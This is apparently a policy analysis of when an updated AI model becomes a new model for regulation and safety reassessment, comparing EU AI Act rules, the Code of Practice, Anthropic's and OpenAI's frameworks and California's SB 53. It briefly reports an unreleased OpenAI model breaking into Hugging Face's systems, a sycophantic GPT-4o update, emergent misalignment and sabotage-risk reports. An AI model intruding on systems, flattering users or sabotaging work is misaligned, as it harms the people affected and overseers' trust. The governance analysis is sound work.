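For now, the only remedy in the Act itself for a provider whose model gradually crosses the threshold is to argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The best argument for a slowly updated model is that it isn't among the most advanced. That standard moves over time, because the Commission compares the model with others at the time of notification. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The example model should have a fair chance, since it is barely over the threshold and perhaps a generation behind.

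The provider still has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safety measures it has already taken, because the Commission regards those as managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

Even after the Commission excuses a model, the provider must notify the Commission again if there is a "substantial change" in the facts behind the decision. The Commission doesn't say how many weekly updates amount to a substantial change. The provider then has to decide whether the model is still the one the Commission excused, rather than count FLOP.

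A provider whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold and whose arguments against the classification failed, so that classification may be harder to undo. Because cumulative compute can only go up, the model could stay in the systemic-risk class even after falling well behind the frontier.

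## When does an updated model need a new safety assessment?

A safety rule can require new tests after an update whether or not the update created a new model. This matters most under the European lifecycle rule, which treats a provider's updates to a model as part of that same model. If the provider only had to assess new models, it would do so once, before the first release. The EU's Code of Practice and the companies' own safety frameworks mostly base the need for reassessment on how much the model's abilities and risks have changed. California's law combines the two approaches by requiring a report for a substantially modified version of an existing model.

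### What the EU Code requires after a change

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), has the most detailed rules, but it covers only models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission treats it as one way for a provider to show that it complies with the AI Act. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

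In the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, such as versions fine-tuned for different purposes or given different tools or safeguards. When signatories assess risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the least safeguarded and the most widely used. When they compare models, the word means a single version. Under this definition, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would be two versions of one model, so an assessment that covered only Fable would be incomplete.

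Signatories carry out a full assessment before they put a model on the market. They identify its risks, analyse them with evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable and add safeguards if they aren't. They then send the AI Office a Model Report, in which they have to justify the decision and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

A signatory must repeat the process and update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives these examples:

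- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or resources have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different products.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
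- Better evaluation methods, or other developments, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

None of these depends on a compute ratio. Letting a model reason for longer can require a new assessment even though it adds nothing to the model's training compute. Continued pretraining on a trillion tokens might not require one if the provider had good evidence that the model's abilities and tendencies had barely changed.

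If a deliberate change to the model requires an updated report, the provider must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. If the update has another cause, such as an incident, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish. It must then give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally, so the Office may not read about a change until customers are already using it.

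A provider can't know whether an update has materially changed a model without testing it. The Code therefore also requires lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points throughout the model's life. The provider chooses these points, which can depend on time, training compute, development stage or number of users, and has to justify them in its safety framework. For example, if a provider tests whenever compute has grown by 5%, it would test a model that started at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and gains 5 × 10^22 a week about every nine weeks. If the results look worrying, the provider does a deeper assessment.

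A provider must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. A provider that updates weekly would release about 26 versions between reports, and a five-hour loop like Cursor's would produce nearly 900.

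### Relying on an earlier assessment

Signatories don't have to repeat parts of an old assessment that are still appropriate. After an update that changes only a chatbot's tone, a provider could probably keep its results on biological weapons if it had some reason to think the training had not affected them.

The "similarly safe or safer" status is more formal. The provider compares the model with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full process, with a report to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model in detail and have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that providers know their own models this well. For another company's model, the provider would need the weights and everything else that a full assessment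 requires, which is rarely available.

The updated model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Small gains don't count if they leave the risk materially the same.
3. The provider knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

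A model can therefore qualify for one risk and not another. If it qualifies, the provider doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. The provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of the model's report, an exemption that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes. It must still do its own assessment and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

The second condition is harder to check than it looks. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and both versions get about half of them right. If the two runs are independent, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 percentage points, so the benchmark could not reliably detect a real gain of 3 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 19,000 questions. The Code tells providers to allow for measurement error with a sufficiently wide safety margin, so a noisy test should make the exemption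 harder to claim.

A series of small gains across updates is a bigger problem. A similarly safe model goes through the provider's own assessment and appears in a report, so it can apparently serve as the reference for the next update. If each update adds 2 points on the 500-question benchmark, no comparison between consecutive versions would reveal the gain, but after five updates the model would be 10 points ahead of the original. A comparison with the original would probably show the gain by the fourth update. The Code doesn't clearly rule out this chain of references, although its general instruction to interpret the rules in light of their purpose gives the AI Office a good argument against it. Requiring that outside evaluators have tested the reference model would be a simple fix.

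### How Anthropic's triggers changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect in September 2023. It set a three-month interval for evaluations and mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to keep test results valid while a model was scaled up further.

Neither number worked well. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that the extra time made them better. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing. It also found that the evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't make such predictions with confidence.

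A buffer based on scale would also work poorly for updated models. By Robinson's figure, Composer 2 took four times the compute of its base, so it would fall within a sixfold margin on raw compute, even though it scored 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic has usually thought in terms of effective scale, which also counts more efficient training. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which three times the compute and a threefold gain in efficiency make a ninefold scale-up. Effective scale is a better measure of progress, but outsiders can't calculate it without knowing how efficient the developer's methods are.

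Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this system with Risk Reports, which cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models together. Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a model between reports and determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it analyses that model's risks separately. The risks are chemical and biological weapons, serious misalignment and automated AI research. The policy also sets a 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated AI research.

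Under the April 2026 version, Anthropic compared a new model only with those in the most recent Risk Report. Now it also counts models analysed in system cards. Suppose Anthropic treated a 15% gain in some measure of ability as significant, and released several models that each improved on the last by 5%. Under the April wording, the third release would need a separate analysis, because it would be almost 16% ahead of the model in the Risk Report. Under the current wording, if each system card analysed the relevant risks, each release would be compared with the previous one, and none would reach the 15% threshold. The newer wording saves repeated work, but it makes gradual change easier to miss.

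The regular Risk Reports limit this weakness. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might wait about seven months for the next report. Anthropic still publishes a system card with each new model, so customers would have test results in the meantime. The policy requires outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one, and that review can be private.

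### OpenAI's tests for each release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safety tests to releases. During "each covered deployment", the company measures three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High threshold in any of them, OpenAI must put strong safeguards in place before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development.

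OpenAI explains in the framework that advances in reasoning let it unlock new abilities "without as much training" as before, and so release better models more often. That is a good reason not to use training compute as the trigger for a new assessment. OpenAI responded to the faster pace with automated evaluations that it could run on every release, and occasional deeper studies to check that the automated ones still worked. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that this came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

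Thresholds are useful for deciding on safeguards, but a model can change a lot without crossing one. An update could make it much better at hacking without reaching High, or more dangerous in ways the three categories don't cover. The categories leave out manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess. OpenAI (2026) filled part of this gap in May with its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation and applies the company's practices to the Code and to California's law.

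| Rule | What prompts a new assessment | Regular schedule |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to believe the old justification no longer holds | Every six months for the most capable models |
| Anthropic's current policy | A public model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Each "covered deployment" | Periodic deeper studies |

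OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connects both events to the company's work on stronger safeguards at every stage of training.

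By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to customers, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Whether an update needs these reviews depends on whether it counts as a new model. If each new checkpoint starts at the research stage, every update needs both reviews, however small. But an update might need neither if it counts as part of a model that customers already have. The first interpretation is safer and probably closer to what OpenAI intends, since it trains its frontier models in isolated environments.

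### What developers did with recent updates

When developers update a model, they can publish a full system card, an addendum (a short supplement to an earlier card, covering only what changed), or nothing. Anthropic's separate analysis of a more capable model works like an addendum to its Risk Report.

Anthropic published both a system card and a separate report on the risk of sabotage for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It had promised to write such a report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". Because the reference point was fixed, a series of small improvements would eventually have required a new report. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, but said this was becoming harder to establish and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

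GPT-5.6, from June 2026, also got a full system card. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests the flagship version, Sol, could find security flaws and build parts of an attack but could not complete one alone. OpenAI also used automated attacks to look for prompts that would defeat the safeguards in many situations, and hired outside testers to try creative ones.

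Irregular, an AI security company, compared Sol with GPT-5.5 and found Sol slightly better at hacking, particularly on longer and more complex tasks. It discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, though it still struggled with well-defended targets. Even a slight gain like this makes the "similarly safe or safer" test hard to meet, because the provider would have to show that better performance on long attacks left the risk unchanged. OpenAI didn't need the exemption because outsiders had tested the model.

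The two companies' tests aren't directly comparable, because one report focused on sabotage by the model itself and the other set of tests on misuse by people. But both developers did substantial new work for a release whose version number had gone up by only 0.1. Even if Sol came from the same pretraining run as GPT-5.5, and European law therefore treated them as one model, the case for testing Sol would be just as strong.

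OpenAI has also withheld an update. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Updates without a new version number have received less public scrutiny. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, but had no launch test for the fault users noticed. The stronger checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview became widely known partly because a government institute tested it. Cursor describes checking each new Composer checkpoint for significant regressions before release, which tests quality rather than danger.

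### Would testing every update be worth the delay?

Critics make a strong point that small updates can change a model's behaviour a great deal, yet every framework lets the developer decide which changes are important enough for a full assessment. A developer in a hurry has an incentive to decide that an update is minor, and the public usually can't check. Under the EU Code, providers must at least keep a record of key decisions in their risk assessments and give it to the AI Office on request.

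Testing every version in full isn't practical, however. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk. A company that updated its model weekly would have four newer versions by the time it finished testing one, and Cursor's five-hour loop would have produced more than 130. Testing all 52 weekly versions for 20 business days each would take over 1,000 working days, or about four teams working full-time for a year. Repeat tests should be quicker because evaluators can reuse materials, but testing would still delay each release.

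Hurried tests can also give misleading results. Anthropic found that some of its evaluations in the first year lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Running a weak test on every update may give less protection than running a thorough one twice a year, especially if people treat a pass as proof of safety.

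Reassessment rules are less of an obstacle to quick fixes than they first appear, at least under the EU Code. A provider has to reassess a model when a change undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, and a fix that only makes the model safer doesn't do that. Returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, should need little new testing if the old assessment still holds. A company can also block a dangerous request with a filter or change the system prompt within hours, without retraining. Delay matters more when the only remedy is further training, because that could fix one fault and introduce another. Some retesting is then sensible, and the provider can limit who uses the old version in the meantime.

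The practical disagreement is therefore about which quick tests to run and when they should lead to slower ones. Automated tests can detect a drop in refusals or a jump in hacking scores, but they won't detect a fault that nobody thought to test for. User complaints and incident reports can reveal such faults, but only after the harm has started. This is partly why the Code requires providers to monitor their models after release.

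Companies dislike fixed schedules more than any other part of such rules. They argue that regular reports repeat what regulators already know and take engineers away from safety work. The complaint is fair for a model that hasn't changed, and the Code exempts such models. But for a model that changes every week, the regular report is the only full check that doesn't depend on someone first noticing a problem.

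## Which test of sameness handles the hard cases best?

A safety rule can require new tests without anyone deciding whether an update created a new model. That question is harder to avoid when applying rules on deadlines, training summaries and provider duties, and the Commission's guidelines haven't settled it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) still lists how much change creates a new general-purpose model among the uncertainties in the AI Act.

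### Six tests and five cases

Each of the following tests compares a model with an earlier one, the original. The model is new if:

- Weights: any of its weights differ from the original's.
- Name: the provider offers it under a new model name.
- Pretraining run: it comes from a different large pretraining run. Training that continues from an existing checkpoint belongs to the old run.
- Added compute: the training since the original used more than a third of the original's compute. This is the European Commission's figure, applied here to every developer and not only to outsiders.
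- Measured change: its abilities or risks differ from the original's by more than a set amount on agreed tests.
- Who trained it: someone other than the original provider did the further training, and not on the provider's behalf.

The Commission currently combines two of these, since an outsider becomes a provider by adding more than a third.

The hard cases are Composer 2, compared with Kimi K2.5; DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with V3; two branches of one trunk, such as Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct, which could count as one model or two; the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which kept the old name; and the imaginary model that starts at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and gains 5 × 10^22 every week.

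| Test | Composer 2 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Two branches | Silent snapshot change | Weekly updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | New | New | Two models | New | New every week |
| Name | New | New | Two models | Same | Same |
| Pretraining run | Same | Same | One model | Same | Same |
| Added compute | New | Probably same | Probably one model | Probably same | New after 60 weeks |
| Measured change | Probably new | Probably new | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests | New at some point, if the changes add up |
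| Who trained it | New | Same | One model | Same | Same |

All five cases are new models under the weights test and none are under the pretraining-run test, so neither test can help a regulator pick out the updates that deserve attention. The other tests classify only some of the cases as new, but they differ on which ones.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the most awkward case. DeepSeek did the work itself, and the context extension took at most 30% of the chip time used to pretrain V3, though post-training would add to that. Yet V3.1 scored far higher than V3 on a multilingual coding benchmark. A downstream business that had tested V3 for coding would have learned little about V3.1.

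The pretraining-run test looks wrong for Composer 2. About three quarters of the compute came after Kimi K2.5, and Cursor chose the data, the rewards and the purpose. The GPT-4o update is the reverse case. It probably used very little compute, but users noticed the difference within days.

### Weights and names

The weights test is the right one for evidence because an evaluator tests particular weights. The two checkpoints called Claude Mythos Preview show how confusing results become when nobody records which checkpoint produced them. The weights test fails as a legal test because a single training step would create a new model.

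*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the problem to the ship of Theseus, whose owners gradually replace every plank. One can imagine a model with every part modified that behaves exactly as before. The study concludes that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, so a regulator has to choose a point that suits the rule's purpose.

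For models that developers retrain often, the training recipe may be a better unit than the weights. EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to declare the accuracy that users can expect. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) treats a retrained system's accuracy as a property of the recipe, because the accuracy of one checkpoint doesn't establish that of the next. A test based on the recipe would suit Cursor's five-hour loop, where the recipe stays the same for many updates. It would also have flagged the GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI changed the mix of rewards. But developers adjust recipes constantly, and outsiders can't see them.

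A model's name is easy to check and gives some evidence of whether the model is new. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal analysis of the AI Act, accept a change of version number, such as GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, as a sign of a new model but not as proof. They also argue that a company that puts its own brand on someone else's general-purpose model should count as its provider, because it uses its reputation to win people's trust in the model. On that view, Cursor could be a provider whatever its compute ratio. They argue by analogy, since the Act's branding rule covers only high-risk systems.

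The objection to a naming test is that providers choose the names. A company could avoid new duties by updating its models silently, which is the behaviour a regulator would least like to encourage.

### The pretraining run and the identity of the trainer

The AI Office argued for the pretraining-run test in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*. The large run builds a model's general capabilities, and later work mostly specialises or improves them. The test is also easy for a provider to apply, because starting such a run is always a deliberate decision. But the AI Office warned that its focus on the large run was "especially likely to change" as technology developed.

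*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives the main reason to doubt a test based on the pretraining run. It reported growing evidence that leading companies were struggling to improve models by scaling up pretraining, and warned that rules built on that pattern would suffer. The forecast now looks too strong, since developers still start large new runs, and Cursor moved on to one. But the share of compute spent after pretraining has grown. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say that it was once about 1% and that observers had since put it at 10 to 20%. For Composer 2, the share was much higher. The more of a model's training comes after pretraining, the less we can infer about the finished model from its pretraining run.

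The best argument for asking who did the training is that whoever trained the model knows what data went in and can test the result, while the original developer may not know that the modified version exists. Hacker and Holweg say that a model developed by another entity will generally qualify as new. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes two ways policymakers could act on this. They could make downstream developers test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents, or make the original developer add safeguards and limit what others can modify.

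On its own, though, this test doesn't measure how much the model changed. A single training step by an outsider would create a new model, but a trillion-token run by the provider would not. The answer could even depend on a merger. If Moonshot had bought Cursor before Composer 2, the same training would have counted as the provider's own and would not have created a new model.

### Added compute

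Compute has practical advantages over the alternatives. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify, and notes that compute thresholds automatically exempt smaller developers. A company can also estimate compute before training, but it cannot know a model's test scores in advance. This matters because operators of AI systems need to anticipate which modifications will bring new obligations, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

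When the AI Office proposed its thresholds in April 2025, it assumed that few or no outside modifications reached the one for systemic-risk models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Eleven months later, Cursor released Composer 2.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that compute is as easy to define as its supporters say. They ask, for example, whether a developer should count compute twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and whether to count an experimental technique that brought no gain. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out discarded branches and repeated calculations would let developers hide much of their work. Small omissions can decide the result when the test uses a ratio. Suppose a modifier adds 36 units of compute to a base of 100, and 4 of the 36 went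 into discarded branches. The ratio is 0.36, above one third, if the modifier counts those branches, and 0.32, below one third, if it doesn't.

The more basic objection is that a little training can greatly change how a model behaves. Hacker and Holweg point to research on emergent misalignment, in which minimal fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in ways nobody intended. In their example, a company fine-tunes an advanced model on hate speech, perhaps using a tiny fraction of the original compute and without the original developer's involvement.

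Any dividing line also gives people a reason to work around it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company using a high-risk system might steer it with prompts instead of fine-tuning it to argue that the change was not substantial, even if the effect was the same. Compute-based rules create a similar incentive.

### Measuring the change

If a rule is meant to show when old information about a model has stopped being true, the obvious approach is to measure how much the model has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

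One compares capability profiles. Evaluators estimate how difficult a task each version can handle in four cognitive domains, then add up the absolute differences. This sum is the L1 distance:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here a and b are the levels of the original and the altered model. A loss matters as much as a gain, so a model that lost a skill could also count as new.

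Published benchmark scores can roughly stand in for these levels. DeepSeek-V3.1's scores differ from the previous V3 release's by 25.2 points in coding, 6.5 in science and 1.5 in mathematics, a total distance of 33.2. That is a large change by most standards, but most of it is in coding. A regulator interested in general ability might reasonably call V3.1 the same model, while one interested in hacking risk might not.

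The other method checks whether two versions answer individual questions alike, allowing for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each version gets 80% of a set of four-option questions right. Two unrelated models with those scores would agree about 65% of the time. If the two versions pick the same option on 90% of questions, their similarity, corrected for this chance agreement, is 0.71. If they agree on only 70%, it is 0.13. This method finds changes that an average score hides, but the result depends heavily on which questions the evaluators choose.

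Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because general-purpose models do many things and a profile captures broad change. But the GPT-4o update made the model more sycophantic, and since sycophancy is a tendency, not an ability, a profile of abilities might have barely changed. The researchers suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave that for later work. OpenAI's own launch tests didn't measure sycophancy either. Any test based on measured change can miss changes in things it doesn't measure.

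Pacchiardi and colleagues also decline to set a threshold, which they consider a policy choice. They concede that testing may be moderately burdensome, so they propose calibrating simpler measures, such as compute, that might predict the results. Researchers would apply one kind of modification at several strengths to several models, measure how far each profile moved, and check whether the simpler measure predicted the change. For continued pretraining, this could show whether anything distinctive happens around one third.

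Hacker and Holweg propose a quicker combination. They would keep a compute threshold of one third for outsiders and add consequence scanning, a structured look at what could go wrong because of the modification. Either exceeding the threshold or creating a major new risk would normally make the modifier a provider. This would catch the hate-speech model, which the threshold alone would miss. But the scan depends on foresight, and the company doing it has an incentive not to find major risks.

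Of the six tests, measured change handles the hard cases best, because it is the only one aimed at what users and regulators need to know. It can't work alone, since somebody has to decide when to measure. Compute, a new name or a change of recipe could each be a reason to measure, and the results could then determine whether the model is new.

For a model that changes weekly, the tests have to be quick and the pass mark has to be set beforehand. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. Retraining that follows the plan and meets its acceptance criteria needs no new marketing submission. If an update fails, the FDA recommends recording the failure and not releasing the update. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't count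 as substantial if the provider planned and assessed them at the start.

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered applying this to general-purpose models but knew of no technique for predicting how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change behaviour. But acceptance criteria don't require such a prediction, because the developer only has to check each update against the agreed limits before releasing it. Criteria for a chatbot would be harder to write than criteria for a device with one medical use.

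### Three steps of 30%

A common weakness of threshold tests is that someone can cross the line in small steps. Suppose a base model took 100 units of compute and three companies modify it in turn. In one case, each adds 30% of the base model's compute. In the other, each adds 30% of the total compute used to make the model it received.

| After modification | Total added, at 30% of the first model each time | Total added, at 30% of the predecessor's total each time |
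|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 69 |
| 3 | 90 | 119.7 |

Each step is less than one third of the amount it is measured against, but by the end the companies have nearly doubled the original compute in one column and more than doubled it in the other.

If one company did all three steps, the answer is easy. It should add them together, as Pistillo and Villalobos would have it do under their own 15% rule. Three separate companies are harder, because the Commission's criterion compares a modification with "the original model", and a chain has several candidates:

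- The predecessor. Each company compares its work with the model it received, including all earlier compute. This is the most natural reading, and the easiest for a company that knows its base model. But nobody in the chain ever becomes a provider. After ten steps of 30%, the total would be almost 14 times the first model's compute, and about 93% of it would fall outside anyone's provider duties.
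- The first model. If each company counts everything added since then, the chain crosses one third at the second step. From then on, every later modifier is a provider, even one that fine-tunes on a few hundred examples.
- The last documented version. Companies count everything added since the most recent version whose maker took on provider duties. In the right-hand column, the second company crosses the line with 69 units. Its model, at 169 units, becomes the new reference, and the third company's 50.7 units are only 30% of that.

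The last documented version seems the best baseline. It limits how much undocumented training can build up, and it doesn't make every later modifier a provider. Its drawback is that the second company becomes responsible after adding only 30% to the model it received, partly because of training it didn't do and may not know about. Each modifier would need to pass on a record of its compute and data. The rule could also excuse a company that had no way of knowing about the earlier training, as the AI Office's draft did for outsiders whose training took a model past 10^25 FLOP.

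A fixed threshold, such as the ones in the AI Office's draft, removes the argument about what to divide by, but companies could still split the work into pieces that each stay below it.

The same problem affects the weekly model. Each update adds about 0.6% to its predecessor, so the model would never count as new compared with last week's version. Measured against the first release, the updates add up to one third after 60 weeks.

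Measuring change can also miss gradual drift if evaluators compare only neighbouring versions. Suppose three updates each raise a different ability by one level, and a model counts as new when its distance from the original exceeds two. Each update moves the model by only one level, but after all three it is three levels from the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the L1 distance partly because changes in the same direction add up. If the measure were only the largest change in any one ability, the distance would still be one. Measurement errors add up too, so evaluators should test the current version directly against a fixed reference rather than add up weekly results.

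### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models, which would make much of this debate unnecessary. The law might cover a company once its annual spending on AI research or on compute passed a certain amount. They compare this with financial services and insurance, where American regulators supervise firms whose products change quickly. They estimate that five to ten US companies build frontier systems.

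They use OpenAI's o1-mini to show why they distrust model thresholds. The model was better at coding than many frontier models, but almost certainly took too little training compute for California's SB 1047 to have covered it. They also describe a case that none of the six tests handles, in which a model above the threshold discovers a better architecture and its developer uses that to train a new model with much less compute. The new model owes its abilities to the old one but shares none of its weights. If the law covers the developer instead, nobody has to decide whether the new model inherits the old one's status.

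A covered company would also have the same duties whether V3.1 was a new model or an update. Nobody would have to divide the compute from a shared training run among the models that branch from it, and weekly updates couldn't push a model over a threshold.

Moving the boundary to the company would bring its own difficult cases. Regulators would have to define research spending and decide which affiliates to include. If two companies shared the training of one model, both might stay below the spending threshold. Cursor might have been too small to be covered on its own, then come under the law when a larger company bought it.

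Safety tests would still go out of date after an update. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company's broader duties might include some requirements that focus on the properties of models. A regulator could ask developers to report at fixed intervals on everything they offer, as Anthropic already does voluntarily. It would then need a rule only for changes too important to wait for the next report. Incident reports would still have to identify the exact snapshot.

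California has already mixed the two approaches. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in revenue. Frontier developers of any revenue must report on each new or substantially modified frontier model they deploy. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), large developers must review their frameworks, including their definition of a substantial modification, at least once a year. The revenue test therefore determines who needs a framework, but smaller frontier developers must still decide which modifications are substantial.

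Open weights are the biggest gap in a law based purely on developers. A company with a modest budget can download a powerful model and remove its safeguards with very little training, while staying far below any sensible spending threshold. Lawmakers could rely on the original developer to limit the risk before release, or on other laws that punish harmful use. If they instead placed duties on the modifier, they would again have to specify how much modification triggers those duties.
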